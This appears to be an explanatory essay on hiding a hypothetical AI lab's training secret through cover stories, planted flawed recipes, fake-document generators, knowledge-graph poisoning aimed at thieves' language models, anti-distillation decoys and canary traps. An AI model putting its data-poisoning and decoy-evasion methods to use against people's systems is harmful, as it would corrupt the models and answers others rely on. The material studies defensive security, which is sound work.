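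A gap like this is informative because it is unlikely to happen by chance. As a rough estimate, a group that publishes an average of four papers a year at random times will publish nothing in about 2% of years. Two such groups working independently will both publish nothing in about 0.03% of years. Flerov saw most of a field fall silent, which is even less likely to happen by chance.

The independence assumption makes the inference look stronger than it was, because the war was also moving physicists into radar, which would have stopped many of them from publishing even without a bomb project. Radar work would also have made a good cover story, since it was partly true.

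### A better cover for Lantern

The memory-saving story fails almost at once, because Lantern needs extra memory later in each run. Suppose Marlow instead calls the project a study of how models learn from difficult text.

| What other teams see | "A project to save memory" | "A study of difficult text" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harder batch of text arrives partway through | Doesn't explain it | Explains it directly |
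| Runs need more memory later on | Contradicts it | Explains it, if staff say the study takes extra measurements |
| Operators save a backup at 40% | Could explain it | Explains it, since researchers may want to repeat that part |
| A setting falls as models get larger | Doesn't explain it | Explains it, if the setting controls how often staff take measurements |
| Scores dip after 40%, then climb steeply | Doesn't explain it | Explains the dip but not the climb |

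Extra memory is strong evidence against a memory-saving project, but it is about as likely under the difficult-text study as under the truth. The factor L is therefore close to 1, and the reader learns very little from it. The steep climb still favours the truth, because studying a model does not by itself improve it. Marlow would do better to restrict access to the progress chart than to stretch the story to explain the climb. Another drawback of the improved story is that it reveals that difficult text matters.

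Lantern's saving in computation is harder to explain away. If Marlow rents fewer chips, a competitor who follows the chip market may notice that Marlow's models are as good as ever. If Marlow spends the saving on larger models, its chip use will look normal, but its models will look too good for the computation used. Marlow could credit better data, which is partly true. Suppliers can also reveal the size of a project. *Defining the Future of the NRO for the 21st Century* describes how the NRO, which runs American spy satellites, hid its relationships with contractors partly to conceal the breadth of its work.

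Inside the company, Marlow can remove one clue without lying. If every training run saves backups at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the backup at 40% no longer stands out. The extra backups take up some storage, but the explanation for them is true, so it will hold up under any questioning.

Hiring can also reveal what a project is working on. McCadden warns that once people are publicly identified with an agency, nothing can reliably separate them from it again. A competitor would wonder why a famous specialist in ordering training data had joined a memory-saving project. Marlow could advertise for general research posts and recruit for several teams at once. Similarly, under the 2015 manual, a contractor may discuss only topics of general interest with a prospective subcontractor, without mentioning the government agency or the scope of the work.

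If the data-filter team has averaged four papers a year and suddenly stops, a competitor can infer, as Flerov did, that the work has become secret. The team could keep publishing real work that Marlow doesn't need to protect. Marlow could also hold back papers from every team at once, so that the gap doesn't point to data filtering. False papers would fill the gap as well, but they would waste the effort of everyone who tried to build on them.

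### Operation Merlin

The best-documented attempt to plant a false technical design is Operation Merlin, in which the CIA tried to give Iran flawed plans for part of a nuclear weapon. Many of the details emerged in January 2015 at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of leaking the operation to the journalist James Risen. Marcy Wheeler, who reported on the trial, pieced the timetable together from the testimony.

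1. The CIA began work in the summer of 1996. It took nine months to produce a design that worked, using intelligence from a Russian source.
2. A US national laboratory then spent eight months inserting flaws and testing them.
3. A red team of American experts searched the plans for flaws. They found about a quarter of them, but still built something workable in five months.
4. The CIA needed more than another year to get approval for the operation, including export control approval.
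5. In early 2000 a Russian engineer with the codename Merlin took the plans to Vienna.

The two technical stages took seventeen months, but the flaws delayed the red team by less than five, because building from correct plans would also have taken some time. The comparison is a little unfair to the CIA, since Wheeler notes that there is no reason to think Iranian engineers could have worked as fast as the American experts, and it is unclear how good the "workable" result was. But the dozens of hidden errors were supposed to keep the Iranians busy for years on a device that would never work, according to AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*.

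Merlin had trouble finding Iran's mission in Vienna, and when nobody answered the door, he left the envelope in a mailbox under a newspaper. He was supposed to include an American address so that the Iranians could pay for the missing parts of the plans, but he thought this would look suspicious and left an email address instead. The Iranians never replied. Merlin testified that he and senior CIA officials considered the mission a success, but without a reply there is no sign that anyone in Iran tried to use the plans.

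The plans mixed careful and careless work. Wheeler reports that their makers left gaps of the kind a Russian engineer might have, because Russia's weapons programme was also compartmented. But the parts list was in English, and a laboratory scientist admitted under questioning that he had never seen a Russian plan with one.

Merlin himself caused a different problem. The CIA had not told him about the flaws, partly for his own safety. When he saw the documents in November 1998, he said at once that the drawing and the parts list didn't match, as Wheeler describes in another report from the trial. A technical officer at the meeting could not answer him immediately. The CIA officer handling Merlin at the time testified that Merlin was always trying to make the documents more complete. At Marlow, a conscientious engineer who doesn't know that an error was planted may correct it.

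In Risen's account, as presented at trial, the flaws were obvious, Merlin had second thoughts about the mission, and he warned the Iranians in his letter that something was wrong. Prosecutors argued that Merlin's letter only offered more information in return for payment, and that Sterling had invented the story of obvious flaws. Merlin called parts of Risen's book completely untrue, including the passage about his second thoughts. A senior CIA officer judged some paragraphs of Risen's chapter true, some incorrect and some "overstated".

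The testimony about November 1998 supports Risen on one point, since Merlin did think the documents were inadequate. But he was complaining about missing parts, and the CIA had always meant to hand over an incomplete set, so his complaint doesn't show that he had found the deliberate errors. Sterling's conviction didn't settle how obvious the flaws were, because the verdict was about who leaked the operation. The red team's results came from the government's side of the case, so they don't depend on Risen being right.

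The CIA also reused the idea. Between 2001 and 2003 it had Merlin approach other countries it thought might want such weapons, and in March 2003 it was trying to reach Iran again. Reuse saves work, but one exposure can spoil several operations. Once the operation was exposed, any government that had heard from a Russian engineer offering help had good reason to recheck what he had sent.

### How a flawed recipe can help the reader

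The red team missed three quarters of the flaws and still succeeded. This is possible because some flaws don't matter much and building from the plan shows where it fails. The true parts of the plan also save the reader a great deal of searching, as a small calculation for Lantern can show.

An unaided reader choosing among four versions each of the filter, penalty and schedule needs 32.5 tests on average, which cost $65,000. If Marlow plants a recipe that combines some of these versions, the reader tests it, sees no improvement and tries to repair it by changing one part at a time, then two, then all three.

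| What Marlow plants | Average number of tests | Average cost to the reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32.5 | $65,000 |
| A recipe with one false part | 6 | $12,000 |
| A recipe with two false parts | 24 | $48,000 |
| A recipe with three false parts | 51 | $102,000 |

A recipe with one false part saves the reader $53,000 compared with an unaided search, so Marlow would have done better to plant nothing. A recipe with two false parts still helps the reader more than it hinders. The reader spends more than in an unaided search only if all three parts are false, and then only $37,000 more.

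The calculation assumes the reader responds to a failed test by repairing the recipe. A reader who decides the whole approach is worthless will give up, which is what Marlow wants. The red team had been looking for flaws from the start, so it was unlikely to give up. A competitor that has stolen a seemingly genuine recipe might, especially if it has other projects to fund.

### Paying for belief with the truth

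Marlow cannot make everything in the recipe false, because a reader will check whatever is easy to check. The names, dates and file formats have to match documents the reader already has, and the small experiments have to come out as described. Marlow could use a language model to draft the supporting paperwork with little effort, but the model could not make a false experiment succeed. The plant therefore has to include true material, ideally material that isn't useful, such as published methods or real results from techniques Marlow has abandoned.

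The best plant may be a true result with its explanation missing. Suppose Marlow applied Lantern's penalty at full strength to a large model before anyone had worked out the scaling rule, and the model came out worse. Marlow could leave that report where a reader is likely to find it and remove every mention of the rule that solved the problem. A reader who repeats the experiment will get the same bad result. To discover that the conclusion is wrong, the reader would have to try weaker penalties on large models, which might cost $2 million a run instead of $2,000. However, the report also confirms that Marlow has worked on such a penalty, so planting it makes sense only if Marlow thinks the reader already knows this.

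People who run double agents also have to release some genuine secrets, and over a longer period, because an agent who hands over only false documents soon loses the other side's trust. In Operation Shocker, the FBI and the US Army used Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant who pretended for more than twenty years to spy for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. Cassidy gave the GRU thousands of pages of documents with official approval. David Wise describes the operation in *Cassidy's Run* (2000).

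Decoys also work better when they match what the other side is already looking for. From 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell, gave France thousands of documents about Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology. France shared them with the United States, so American officials knew what the KGB wanted to buy or steal. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the response, wrote in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996) that the Americans supplied altered products, including faulty computer chips and turbines, and misleading information about military aircraft.

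Vetrov's spying is well documented, but the evidence for the sabotage comes largely from the recollections of participants such as Weiss, who had an interest in its success. The most famous claim, and the weakest, comes from Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, who wrote in *At the Abyss* (2004) that sabotaged software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. No public record confirms Reed's version, and a former KGB officer from the region said that there had been an explosion that year but blamed poor construction.

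### When a rival believes it

A plant can fail in a worse way than by arousing suspicion. The reader may believe it and respond by working harder.

The documents Cassidy passed included false reports about a nerve agent. American chemists had failed to make it stable enough to use, but the reports suggested they had succeeded. The plan was for Soviet chemists to waste years on it. Wise raised the possibility that the deception instead encouraged the work that led to Novichok, a family of nerve agents Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s.

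No public Soviet document connects Cassidy's reports to the Novichok programme, although the timing fits and the GRU valued him enough to keep paying him. The Soviet Union already had a large nerve-agent programme and knew that the United States had one too, so it could have developed Novichok without Cassidy's help.

Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, made a similar claim about biological weapons in *Polyakov's Run* (2000). Dmitri Polyakov was a GRU officer who spied for the United States. According to Garthoff, the FBI used Polyakov and other channels to convince Moscow that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme, at about the time it was giving up such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme.

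There is decent evidence that Soviet scientists believed the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed it. But people who were secretly breaking a treaty might have assumed this anyway. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) traces Soviet work on biological weapons back to the 1920s and describes how Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biologist, helped persuade Soviet leaders in the early 1970s that the military needed modern genetics. The disinformation probably strengthened a suspicion Soviet officials already had, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

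Suppose Marlow writes a false report of a technique that cuts training costs tenfold and lets a competitor steal the report. The competitor might waste a year on the technique, but it might also double its research budget, rush its safety testing and discover something valuable along the way. A false report of failure carries less of this risk because it gives the competitor nothing to pursue. If Marlow plants a false success anyway, it should choose one that would do little harm if the competitor made it work.

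## Mixing fake documents and false data into the research store

The CIA and a national laboratory spent seventeen months on one flawed design, the Merlin plans. Software can turn a real technical document into fifty false ones in seconds, or add hundreds of thousands of false facts to a database. These fakes are cruder than the Merlin plans, but Marlow could use them to fill its research store with chaff. Its staff would also need a way to find the real material.

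### Replacing the important words

*A Fake Online Repository Generation Engine for Cyber Deception* (Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues, 2021) describes FORGE, an early system of this kind. FORGE draws a graph of the concepts in a document to work out which ones matter most. It then replaces some of them with related concepts from an ontology, a catalogue of the terms in a field and how they relate to one another. In Lantern's recipe, "penalty" might become "reward". After testing FORGE on panels of 20 and 10 people, the team concluded that its fakes were highly believable.

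Few specialised fields have a good ontology, and no public ontology will cover an unpublished technique. FORGE also picks the concepts to replace before checking whether convincing replacements exist. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a successor, WE-FORGE, that removes both problems.

1. WE-FORGE reads about 10,000 patents from the field and gives each word an embedding, a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.
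2. It sorts the words into 1,000 clusters. Any word can replace another in its cluster.
3. It scores each noun in the real document. A noun scores highly if it is common in that document and rare in others.
4. It chooses the nouns and their replacements together, by making this quantity as small as possible:

sum of (distance to the replacement × importance of the noun) − λ × (variety among the fakes)

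The number λ sets the weight given to variety. Close replacements are more believable, but they might leave the document correct. WE-FORGE therefore requires a minimum number of replacements in each fake (four in the experiments) and a minimum total distance.

According to Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better 'Canary Trap'*, a patent can contain over 1,000 concepts, each with up to 20 possible replacements, so making a hundred fakes with WE-FORGE involves about two million choices. (Despite the title, these fakes do not identify a leaker.) A faster version chooses only which nouns to replace and draws the replacements at random. It made fifty fakes in twelve seconds or less and fooled more readers.

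The experiments left the most important 5% of nouns unchanged, because changing them makes a fake easier to spot. In Lantern's recipe, those nouns would probably include "penalty" and "difficulty", the words Marlow most needs to hide. In Scientific American's *AI Creates False Documents That Fake Out Hackers*, Rachel Tobac, a security specialist who did not work on WE-FORGE, said such a product would be a huge win if its decoys were believable and released no sensitive details. A fake that keeps most of the real text might still release some.

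### How often readers found the real patent

Abdibayev and colleagues hid each of ten computer science patents among twelve fakes. They asked ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to choose the three versions most likely to be real, and offered extra pay to the best scorers. The workers' first choice was right 23% of the time, and that of ten computer science graduate students 31% of the time, compared with 7.7% for random guessing.

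The students' three choices included the real patent about half the time. They had spent an average of twenty minutes on thirteen patents. A thief with months to read and enough money to test three candidates should do considerably better.

A second experiment, on chemistry patents, compared the two generators. Each real patent had six fakes from FORGE and six from WE-FORGE. FORGE's fakes received 30% of the readers' choices, below the 46% that six documents out of thirteen would receive by chance, so readers could partly recognise them. WE-FORGE's fakes received 59%. The readers' first choice was the real patent only about 12% of the time, but they were again Mechanical Turk workers, who did not have to know any chemistry.

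### Refilling whole passages

WE-FORGE replaces single nouns without considering the words around them, so it could turn "President Joe Biden" into "President Joe Trump", as Hu, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception*. Their system, Fake Document Infilling, hides about a fifth of a document, in pieces ranging from a word to a sentence. A language model then fills each gap using the text before and after it. The system lowers the probability of the original words because the model might otherwise restore them. It leaves the title and first sentence unchanged so that the fake stays on topic.

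Hu and colleagues showed sets of four documents, one real and three fakes from the same generator, to more than 40 computer science students. The students identified the real document 66% of the time when the fakes were infilled and 88% of the time when they came from WE-FORGE, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The two studies used different numbers of fakes, so their percentages are hard to compare directly. The formula L / (L + k), where k is the number of fakes, puts them on one scale. L is roughly how strongly a reader favours the real document over each fake.

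| Generator and readers | Fakes per real document | Correct by chance | Correct first choice | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FORGE and WE-FORGE, chemistry patents, Mechanical Turk workers | 12 | 7.7% | 12% | 1.6 |
| WE-FORGE, computer science patents, Mechanical Turk workers | 12 | 7.7% | 23% | 3.6 |
| WE-FORGE, computer science patents, graduate students | 12 | 7.7% | 31% | 5.4 |
| Fake Document Infilling, mixed documents, computer science students | 3 | 25% | 66% | 5.8 |
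| WE-FORGE, mixed documents, computer science students | 3 | 25% | 88% | 22 |

The WE-FORGE results differ by a factor of four, even between two groups of computer science students. Hu and colleagues used short texts, and their readers spent about three minutes on four WE-FORGE versions, so the readers could compare the versions closely. Hu and colleagues also ran a competitor's system, perhaps not at its best settings. Even so, an L of 5 means that Marlow needs about five times as many fakes to get the protection that perfect ones would give.

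All these results predate current models. Fake Document Infilling used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and WE-FORGE did not use a language model. Machine-written text has improved greatly since then. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish news written by six language models from news written by people. A new version of Fake Document Infilling would therefore contain far fewer clumsy sentences. But readers of technical documents also look for claims that cannot be true, and current models have made such claims easier to find.

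Marlow's recipes also include code. *HoneyCode* (Nguyen, Liebowitz and colleagues, 2021) generates fake software repositories, starting with a tree of folders and then adding file names and contents. Its folder trees resemble real ones much more closely than those from earlier generators. That might occupy an intruder who is browsing, but a thief can also run the code, which may reveal that it is fake.

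### Comparing the copies

A reader who has all the versions can compare them without understanding them. Suppose Marlow makes twelve fakes of a page, and each fake has a one-in-three chance of replacing any given important word. The original word will appear in about nine of the thirteen versions. A simple program can take the most common word at each position and recover most of the real page.

Skillicorn, Li and Chen (2018) saw a related weakness in *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration*, when one of them built a generator of fake documents and another tried to pick out the real one. When they plotted the versions by the words each used, the real document tended to lie away from the cluster of fakes, although it was not always the furthest away.

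A thief who knows how the generator works can sometimes identify the original for certain by comparing versions. *Randomized Generation of Adversary-Aware Fake Knowledge Graphs to Combat Intellectual Property Theft* (Kang, Molinaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that makes each fake by adding or deleting one fact. If the original has 100 facts, one fake might have 99 and another 101. Those two differ by two facts, so neither could have been made from the other, and the version with 100 facts must be real.

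They call a generator "adversary-aware" if knowing its method would not help a thief pick out the original. This requires that every version in the set would have been equally likely to produce that set if it had been the original. Their solution sorts the acceptable versions into separate groups, then draws the fakes from the group that contains the original. The guarantee covers only clues from the generation process, so a thief could still rule out a version that describes a method that plainly wouldn't work.

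Diagrams and tables cause another problem. In *Generating Fake Documents using Probabilistic Logic Graphs*, Han, Molinaro and colleagues note that FORGE changes a concept in the text but leaves it unchanged in a figure. They propose converting text, equations, tables and flowcharts into one kind of graph, so that a change carries through to all of them. Their system also applies rules about what makes sense in a field, such as requiring a decision point in a flowchart to have more than one way out. Marlow would have to write similar rules for training recipes and include the progress charts.

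### Finding the real file again

FORGE and WE-FORGE mark each version with an authentication code, so a user with the right key can identify the real one, as in Rivest's winnowing. Skillicorn and colleagues wanted to protect against an intruder who controls the computer, so they used secret sharing to split the information about which version is real between the computer and the user.

The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the real Lantern recipe is file 7. The user keeps the point (13, 12) and the computer stores the point (10, 6). The line through both crosses the horizontal axis at 7. Either point alone is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. (The real system does the same calculation with whole numbers that wrap round at a chosen prime, which rules out some shortcuts.)

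The system shuffles the file names after every save. If the recipe becomes file 9, the computer replaces its own point with (11, 6), and the user's point stays the same. The system also makes trivial edits to the fakes at random times so that the real recipe isn't the only file with a recent date.

An intruder must then copy every version or sort them on Marlow's machines, where the activity might attract attention. But the computer has to combine the two points whenever somebody opens the recipe, so an intruder watching at that moment can see which file is the real one.

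Skillicorn and colleagues designed their fakes to pass automated checks, such as counts of how often pairs of words occur together. One begins "Freshly supposition focused on exclusive tendency to explain wrong doing", which they admit is gibberish to a human reader. In 2018 such fakes still took a thief time to weed out, because a person had to read every file. A language model can now reject thousands of them for very little money.

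### False facts in a database

Wang and colleagues' keyed filter is the last part of AURA, a larger system they released in January 2026. AURA protects a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact links two items, such as "Titanic, directed by, James Cameron". When a user asks a question, the company's software retrieves facts related to the subject of the question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. AURA adds false facts so that a stolen copy of the graph will mislead the thief's model.

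1. AURA chooses where to put the false facts. It looks for a minimum vertex cover, the smallest set of items that touches every link. Suppose Marlow's graph links Lantern to its filter, penalty and starting point, and links the penalty to its scaling rule. Lantern and the penalty together touch all four links. For graphs with more than 150,000 items, an exact search takes too long, so AURA repeatedly picks a well-connected item, removes its links and carries on.
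2. AURA generates candidates. A link-prediction model, which normally fills in missing facts, suggests likely but false ones, such as Martin Scorsese as the director of *Titanic*. A language model also invents false items, and AURA copies the links of a real item onto each one. In this way "Sinking of the Lusitania" became another film by Cameron.
3. AURA selects the most damaging candidate for each chosen item. It asks test questions with and without the candidate and measures how far the meaning of the answers moves. Choosing at random instead made the false facts 10–15% less harmful.
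4. AURA labels everything. It encrypts a 1 for each false item or link and a 0 for each real one, and stores the result in an ordinary-looking field such as "remark". The encryption has to add fresh randomness each time, or every real fact would carry the same label. The owner's software decrypts the labels of the facts it retrieves and discards the false ones before the model sees them.

Wang and colleagues tested AURA on four public datasets with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B. These models are all much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

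| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Thief's accuracy on film questions, with GPT-4o | 5.3% |
| Authorised users' answers that matched those from the clean graph | 100% |
| Extra delay for authorised users | 1.2% to 14.05%, depending on the dataset |
| False facts that survived the strongest cleaning method | 80.2% |
| Thief's accuracy after that cleaning | 17.7% |

They describe the delay as under 14%, but their worst measurement, on one dataset, was slightly above that. On the other three datasets it was 3% or less, so delay is not a serious objection.

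The cleaning test gave the thief one unrealistic advantage. Wang and colleagues trained the cleaning model, which scores how plausible each fact is, on the original clean graph, which a real thief wouldn't have. Ordinary detectors caught only 3% to 6% of the false facts. But nobody tried cleaning the graph with a language model, which is probably what a thief would do first.

### What a thief still learns

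The 5.3% figure makes AURA look more protective than it would be for Marlow. It covers only questions that the system had answered correctly with clean data, and an answer that mixes true and false facts is scored as wrong. For example, the film *Addicted* is a drama and a thriller. With false facts in the graph, the model answered "Thriller, Drama, Comedy", which was scored as wrong even though it includes both correct genres.

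Mixed answers like this made up 56.6% of the wrong answers on the film dataset. Counting both these and the fully correct answers, about 59% of the thief's answers still contained the true fact. That would be useless to a thief who wants to sell a reliable question-answering service, but it could still help someone piecing together Lantern. If the stolen graph gives Lantern's starting point as "40% or 55%", they have only two values to test.

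The thief's model was also at a disadvantage because its instructions were to treat the retrieved facts as the only source of truth, with no mention that some might be false. A suspicious thief would ask the model to look for contradictions. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can sometimes resolve a contradiction about a famous film from memory, but would have no such memory of a company's private data. Marlow's model scores are private, but much of Lantern resembles published research, which a current model can recall well.

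AURA's security proof shows that a thief cannot read the encrypted labels without the key, but it does not show that the false facts are hard to recognise. A thief who knows that AURA's invented items copy the links of real ones can search for pairs with nearly identical links. One item in each pair is probably false, although the thief still has to work out which.

### Would a thief need a team of experts?

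Wang and colleagues expect a thief to rely on automatic cleaning. They argue that properly checking a valuable graph would take a team of experts, and that a thief with such a team could build the graph instead of stealing it.

This assumes that checking facts costs about as much as discovering them. In the paper, AURA added 252,145 false facts to a film graph of 134,741 real ones. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of $5.71 per fact for Cyc, a large graph handwritten by experts. At that price, the real facts would cost roughly $770,000 to create. A thief would have to check all 386,886 facts, so cleaning the graph would cost as much as building it only if each check cost about $2.

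If a language model can check a fact for one cent, the whole job costs less than $4,000. The model will make mistakes, and it can't look up a private experimental result, but the thief could pay experts to review only the few thousand facts it flags as doubtful. The premise was more reasonable when every check needed a specialist. It still holds where checking a fact requires repeating an expensive experiment.

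A reader who wants one technique doesn't need to remove the false facts from the whole graph. Lantern might account for fifty facts out of hundreds of thousands. An expert could review those fifty in a day, then use training runs to check some of the ones they were unsure about.

AURA also does nothing against Marlow's authorised AI agents, because the filter removes the false facts before the agents read anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an insider could rebuild the graph by asking many questions, and they rely on monitoring and query limits to stop this. Like the monitoring of requests between compartments, those limits would probably miss slow collection through ordinary work. AURA is therefore best used at Marlow against outsiders with stolen files, but even then any tool that skips the filter will give false facts to honest users.

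### The fake tools in Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, by including an extra file in a software package. The code contained a possible example of commercial chaff, apparently meant to hinder distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's recorded outputs.

The code shows that Claude Code could add an "anti_distillation" field, set to "fake_tools", to its requests to Anthropic's servers. It did so only if the developers had built that version with the feature, the user had started Claude Code from the command line, it was connecting directly to Anthropic, and a remote setting was on.

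Commentators inferred that the server responded by adding descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions, so that anyone recording the traffic would collect misleading training data. The names make this likely, but the leak contained the program that runs on users' computers, not the server's code, so it does not show what the fake tools looked like, how often the server added them or whether they harmed a competitor's model. It is also unclear how the decoys would reach the recordings, because someone recording traffic at the user's end cannot see text that the server adds to the instructions unless the server sends it back or the model mentions it in a reply.

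Once the code was public, avoiding the fake tools looked easy. A competitor could remove the field from each request before it reached Anthropic, or use a setting that turned off experimental features. One commentator estimated that a serious copier would find these workarounds after about an hour of reading. Anyone who knew the fake tools' names could also delete those tools from old recordings.

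Anthropic could respond by moving the decision entirely to its servers, where users cannot remove it. It could also change the fake tools often. Each repair takes new engineering work, whereas a company whose filter key leaks can choose another key and relabel its data, though this won't protect copies a thief already has. Kang and colleagues assume that the thief knows how the generator works. Marlow should do the same, because its engineers will change jobs and the generator's code could leak with everything else.

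The tactic may still deter competitors somewhat after it is exposed. A competitor who knows that Anthropic has considered fake tools has a reason to check its recordings for them, which takes effort even if the recordings contain none.

### One page of the Lantern recipe

The page below is from the schedule compartment. A word-replacement generator produced the poor decoy, and a person who knew what other teams can observe wrote the better one. The better decoy attributes the extra memory to larger batches (a batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update).

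| Part of the page | Real page | Poor decoy | Better decoy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main instruction | Load the hard text and switch on the penalty | Load the hard text and switch on the reward | Load the hard text and double the batch size |
| Starting point | 40% of the way through | 60% of the way through | 40% of the way through |
| Backup table | Save at 40% | Save at 40% | Save at 40% |
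| Note on memory | The penalty needs extra memory | The penalty needs extra memory | Larger batches need extra memory |
| Larger models | Weaken the penalty | Weaken the reward | Increase the batch size by less |
| Progress chart | Dips after 40%, then climbs | Dips after 40%, then climbs | Dips after 40%, then climbs |

The text of the poor decoy gives 60%, but the backup table and the chart still indicate 40%. The generator also missed the second mention of the penalty, so the note on memory reveals the word it was supposed to hide. Anyone who compares this page with the other compartments will reject it within minutes.

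The better decoy agrees with all five things that other teams can see. Larger batches do use more memory, and the unexplained setting in the budget sheet could control how much the batch size increases. Someone who only reads the pages has little reason to prefer the real one, so L is close to 1 for these clues. Marlow would still need matching decoys in the filter and evaluation compartments.

Marlow could generate such pages by giving a language model the five observations and asking for other techniques that would produce them. If the request also includes the real recipe, the model's logs will hold the whole secret in one place. It would be safer to supply only the observations and have somebody in the schedule compartment reject any answer too close to the truth.

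The better decoy has two true parts, the hard text and the 40% starting point, so a reader who knew neither would be helped more than misled. Marlow should therefore put this decoy only where a reader would already have seen the other clues. Even there, a reader who does one $2,000 training run will find that doubling the batch size does not save two thirds of the computation.

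## Marking each copy so that a leak shows its source

In a canary trap, each recipient gets a slightly different copy and somebody records who has which, so Marlow can tell whose copy was leaked. A decoy page can't show this, because every reader gets the same page. Tom Clancy coined the name in his novel *Patriot Games* (1987), but intelligence services already used the technique. Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, described it in *Spycatcher* (1987) as a "barium meal test".

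### Six versions of every paragraph

Clancy's hero, Jack Ryan, writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a secret report and gives each of the 96 numbered copies a different combination of versions. He makes the paragraphs lurid to tempt a reporter into quoting them word for word. Ryan mentions more than a thousand possible combinations, which would fit a report with four such paragraphs (6⁴ = 1,296).

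Newspapers rarely print a whole document, so Ryan needs to know how many copies share the published passage. Suppose he rolls a die to choose the wording of each paragraph in each copy.

| Paragraphs quoted | Possible combinations | Other copies that match, on average | Chance that no other copy matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 15.8 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 36 | 2.6 | 7% |
| 3 | 216 | 0.44 | 64% |
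| 4 | 1,296 | 0.07 | 93% |

The dice would also give at least two recipients identical copies about 97% of the time, so Ryan would have to check for duplicates.

Ryan can do better by choosing the mixtures deliberately. He numbers the versions of each paragraph from 0 to 5, picks the first three numbers freely, and then picks the fourth so that all four add up to a multiple of six. If a copy starts with versions 2, 5 and 1, its last paragraph must be version 4. Any three of the numbers determine the fourth, so two different mixtures can never agree on three paragraphs. This leaves 6³ = 216 mixtures, more than enough to give each of the 96 copies its own, and a leak that quotes any three paragraphs now identifies a single copy.

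Six versions of each paragraph aren't enough to do this from two paragraphs, because they give only 36 combinations. With eleven versions of each, a similar rule would cover up to 121 copies, but somebody would have to write 44 paragraphs instead of 24. A language model can now write them in a minute, although Marlow would still have to check that the versions all mean the same thing.

Marlow could also use marks with only two versions, such as "begin" or "start". Seven of these have 128 combinations, enough for 100 staff.

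### The copy that everyone received

Tesla's attempt in 2008 shows how easily a trap can fail. After a series of leaks, Elon Musk reportedly sent each employee a slightly different email, disguised as a request to sign a new confidentiality agreement. Tesla's general counsel then forwarded his own version to the staff with the agreement attached. This gave everyone a copy they could leak without exposing themselves, and helped them realise what Musk was doing.

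The counsel apparently didn't know about the trap, but telling everyone who might forward a document would give it away. Marlow could instead keep its recipes in a system that marks each page when somebody opens it. An engineer could then share a page by sending a link, and the colleague who opened it would get a newly marked copy. This wouldn't help if the engineer pasted the text into an email.

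Even a trap that identifies the leaker may change very little. The producer Harve Bennett marked each script of the third *Star Trek* film and traced a leaked copy to Gene Roddenberry, who had created the series, but Bennett found that he could do nothing about it.

### Alberta's fictitious voters

A trap recently succeeded in Alberta, Canada. The province gives political parties its list of 2.9 million electors for purposes such as fundraising, and each party's copy contains some fictitious voters.

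In April 2026 an anonymous tip led investigators to an online database run by the Centurion Project, a separatist group. The database contained fictitious voters that matched those in the copy of the voter list that Elections Alberta, the province's elections agency, had given to the Republican Party of Alberta in 2025. The agency's lawyer explained this in court, according to *Alberta voter info database shut down amidst probes of alleged data breach*, a Canadian Press report republished by the privacy association FIPA. According to Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026), the agency received credible information on 27 April, ordered the group to stop the next day and obtained an injunction on 30 April, and the database went offline that afternoon.

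The agency had identified the copy within days, but it didn't know how the copy had changed hands. "I don't know if the list was left out on a desk," the lawyer told the judge. A Centurion official said that an unnamed third party had supplied the data. FIPA (2026) suggested that somebody in the political party may have passed the list on, or an outsider may have got into the party's systems. The agency also told the Western Standard, an Alberta news outlet, that parties may hire contractors for some of the work that requires the list, so quite a few people can handle one marked copy. The investigation was still open in late November, according to Global News' *Alberta proposes new limits, penalties for provincial voter list after privacy breach*.

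Elections Alberta now also uses the fictitious voters to check petitions. Its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) explains that staff look for them among the signatures, because a name that belongs to nobody must have come from the list.

None of this recovered the data. In the same message, the agency admits that it cannot prevent a legitimate recipient from misusing the list. The province eventually chose to share less. Under a temporary policy from September, parties get only the number of voters in each area, according to *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach* (Farrell, 2026).

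### Two million marked prompts

A marked list is useful only if somebody finds the leaked copy, but a tripwire alerts its owner directly. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), the security company Dragos describes the largest published test of tripwires in AI prompts. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent AI services nearly two million prompts, each containing different secrets.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes prompts containing secrets such as web links and working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so when somebody used it, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read, which company had handled it and which privacy setting applied.

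The keys exposed thefts at three companies that run AI models for others, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attacker copied every request Dragos sent to one company during a few short periods in late October. Some of the stolen keys came from requests the company had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos inferred that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. The attacker later set off the same alarms by rechecking stolen keys with an AI-driven hacking tool.

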